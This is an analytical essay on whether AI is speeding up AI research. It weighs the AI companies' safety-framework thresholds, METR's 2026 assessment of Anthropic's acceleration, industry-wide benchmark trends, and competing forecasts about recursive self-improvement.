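The large AI companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches specified levels of capability. Anthropic's level for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI. The other levels below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

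| Company | Level | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the doubling lasts |
| OpenAI | High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | An AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
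| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Use of AI raises progress substantially above its 2020–2024 pace, for example to double |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Three of the five levels include a test of speed, and the other two concern how much human work AI can do. None of the five measures what kind of improvement AI finds. OpenAI's example of a generation of improvement is the step between two reasoning models, from o1, which introduced a new kind of training, to o3, which extended it.

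A laboratory could cross a threshold for the speed of AI progress through small gains alone. Suppose its algorithms become three times as efficient each year through about 110 improvements of 1 percent, whose gains compound fully. If AI agents raise the number to 220 a year, efficiency grows ninefold annually, which is twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. All 220 could be better settings or faster kernels.

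One step change might not be enough to sustain a doubled pace of progress. An invention that makes training three times as efficient delivers a year's worth of ordinary progress at once, so the laboratory moves at twice its normal pace that year. If nothing else changes, the average falls to 1.5 times the normal pace over two years and 1.33 times over three. The invention also wouldn't count toward Anthropic's threshold unless it was attributable to AI.

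This is reasonable for thresholds meant to limit risk, because a laboratory that moves twice as fast has half as much time to test each new capability for danger, whether the speed comes from one discovery or hundreds. But a company's announcement that it has or hasn't crossed its threshold would be weak evidence about strong RSI.

In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's first report on these risks for overlooking the chance that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of estimating such effects. By August, Anthropic had published a new risk report that described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet believed to be twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic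 Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times and did not find a sustained doubling.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside check. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

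The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

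Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. He says this reading fails once those unreleased internal models are included. The distinction between a single jump and a lasting change of pace resembles the one between a single invention and a doubled rate of small gains. If scores normally rise 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 10, progress looks 1.67 times as fast that year but only 1.33 times as fast over two years. With a lasting change of pace, the ratio would not shrink this way as the period gets longer.

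A steeper slope can have several causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on real work, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look fast by comparison.

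METR's estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

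It's hard to say whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, even if we accept all of METR's central figures. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase in a speedup of 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as the old pace. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. But AI may already have helped a little during the baseline period. If it made research 15 percent faster then, research is now 1.98 times as fast as it would be without AI, or almost exactly double.

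In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reads the assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

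A gain of 6.5 points on the index usually corresponds to 2.7 times as much training compute, so a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the yearly gain to 30 points would be equivalent to a hundredfold increase. If training compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, the industry-wide figure from Genewein and colleagues, other sources of improvement would have to contribute a factor of about 27 a year, compared with 2.7 when the index gains 15 points a year.

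A jump from 2.7 to 27 is hard to explain by somewhat faster tuning. Anthropic may have found methods that count as step changes, or gains on the index may have become easier to get without an equal gain in the models' general ability. The calculation can't show which explanation is right. It also applies the public index's relationship with compute to Anthropic's own version of the index, and industry averages to one company.

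Anthropic could show whether it is finding new methods or refining old ones by publishing what is speeding up its AI development, but it has decided not to. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision by writing that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His argument is reasonable on both safety and commercial grounds, but it leaves outside readers without the evidence they would need to tell new methods from refinements.

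McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's interviews agree with this, since staff said research advances mainly with AI's help and seldom through fully autonomous work. If AI has produced step changes at Anthropic, it has probably done so by working with people, which makes its contribution hard to measure.

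The employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls in October, staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was 4, the figure that growth modelers used for calibration. METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a person who finishes tasks 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

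### The trend across the industry

If AI had begun to speed up research everywhere, the highest score across all companies should also be rising faster. Epoch AI's public index doesn't clearly show that. Its top score was 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Progress sped up around April 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the top score began rising about 90 percent faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, for September 2024 to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, a gain of about 16 points a year, so the rate of progress among the best public models did not clearly change again in 2026. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, a change people made to the learning algorithm, and came before AI agents were doing much research.

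The public trend and METR's estimate are compatible. One company can double its pace while the industry's best score keeps rising steadily, if that company started behind or another company slowed down. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, which supplied part of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration. And a change that began in October 2025 has had only a year to affect the public trend, which depends on a few models.

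The technology writer Ramez Naam was skeptical about the same period in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In OpenAI's data on the tasks its researchers gave to agents, success rates generally rose from January to July, though the researchers may choose tasks that agents can do. METR's assessment, published two months after Naam's article, is the strongest reply to it. The assessment rests on internal models he could not have seen, but readers can't examine most of the evidence.

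The average growth rate across companies can also rise when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold, total growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year.

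Revenue is only loosely related to research, but the same effect can occur in any measure that combines several laboratories or kinds of task. If agents improve faster at coding than at choosing experiments, and coding makes up a growing part of the benchmarks, the average will accelerate even if progress in neither skill does.

### Forecasts that don't need a new paradigm

Researchers have looked at much of this evidence and reached very different conclusions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some saw AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software. Much of the disagreement is about whether present methods can keep producing gains or AI needs another invention as important as the transformer.

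Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures in their essay for Anthropic. In the first, the trend stalls. More compute and data might not give AI the judgment of a great researcher, in which case progress would require a new idea, perhaps an architecture that replaces the transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also cause a stall. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends mainly on compute. Favaro and Clark think that a stall is unlikely and that we are probably heading into the second future.

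Their main argument is that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. They are right about how researchers spend their time, but the historical record gives less support to the idea that this work produces most of the gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer alone accounted for 72 percent of the doublings in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. An AI that took over all the work between such inventions could still miss the largest gains.

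Favaro and Clark also say that even if Claude never acquires research taste, a conservative reading of their evidence implies "compounding acceleration". This doesn't follow from the division of labor they describe. If setting directions is 5 percent of the work and AI makes the other 95 percent instantaneous, people can do 20 times as much research. That would be a huge gain, but it would happen only once. For the acceleration to compound, AI would also have to keep making the remaining 5 percent more productive, which requires the taste that Claude lacks in this scenario.

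Every capability they can measure has followed the same curve without levelling off. They say it would count against their view, and make the stall the most likely of the three futures, if success on open-ended tasks or the quality of research decisions levelled off for several model generations while compute kept growing.

Clark also told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that there is a better than 60 percent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. This forecast is about autonomy, not how much the design changes. A model could fulfill it by using the existing recipe with slightly better settings, so a correct forecast would not confirm the strong hypothesis. If training a successor still required continual human help at the end of 2028, that would count against the forecast, even if the successor's design were revolutionary.

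A September 2026 paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. The more than 20 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Clark. Such a projection assumes that the present trend continues, and it doesn't require a new paradigm.

METR found that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously. A rough projection from 16 hours in March 2026 depends heavily on which rate is used. Doubling every four months gives about 1,700 hours by June 2028, or ten months of full-time work, while doubling every seven months gives about 230 hours, or six weeks. These are software tasks with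 clear outcomes, and 16 hours is already at the limit of what METR can measure with them. The extrapolation from programming to research would have failed if agents in 2028 could handle month-long programming projects but still gave up on promising research ideas after one small experiment.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to accelerate enough that he wants it slowed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. We can't tell from his position whether he expects the acceleration to come from new architectures or from better versions of present ones.

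Mowshowitz goes further than any of these forecasts, saying that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full RSI less than a year away. METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Forecasters have also predicted too little acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

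### The case that something is missing

Nathan Lambert's skepticism is about the growth rate. He defines RSI as requiring super-exponential growth, so a single doubling of pace isn't enough. If Anthropic's index rose 15 points a year until 2025 and 30 points a year after that, growth at the new pace would still be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR's data cover only one change of pace, so they can't show whether a second is coming.

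Thousands of small improvements could meet this standard if AI found them fast enough, so it doesn't require a new paradigm. Lambert's doubts would be weakened if the pace kept increasing over several generations, say from 15 points a year to 30, then 45, without a matching rise in the growth of compute. If the pace settled at its new level, he would have been right about the feedback even though AI had permanently doubled the speed of research.

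Of these positions, Yann LeCun's most clearly requires a new paradigm. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. The French business magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks predicting the next token of a text is the wrong foundation. For years he has argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that it should learn much of this from video and other sensory data.

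Better scores on coding and mathematics are weak evidence against his view, because he can accept that language models are excellent at tasks with checkable answers. Stronger evidence against it would be a language model that learned an unfamiliar physical task about as efficiently as a person, with no world model built in by its designers. In AI research, the equivalent would be a model that set its own questions, chose which of its failures to pursue, and developed a method that scaled.

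Even if LeCun is right about language models, AI could still improve itself by large steps. If human-level intelligence requires a different architecture, a language model with enough chips might find it without having human-level intelligence itself. AlphaEvolve discovered a better way to multiply matrices while lacking most of a mathematician's understanding. Testing a new architecture would again be difficult, because it might look worse than a well-tuned transformer until researchers had spent years and a great deal of compute developing it.
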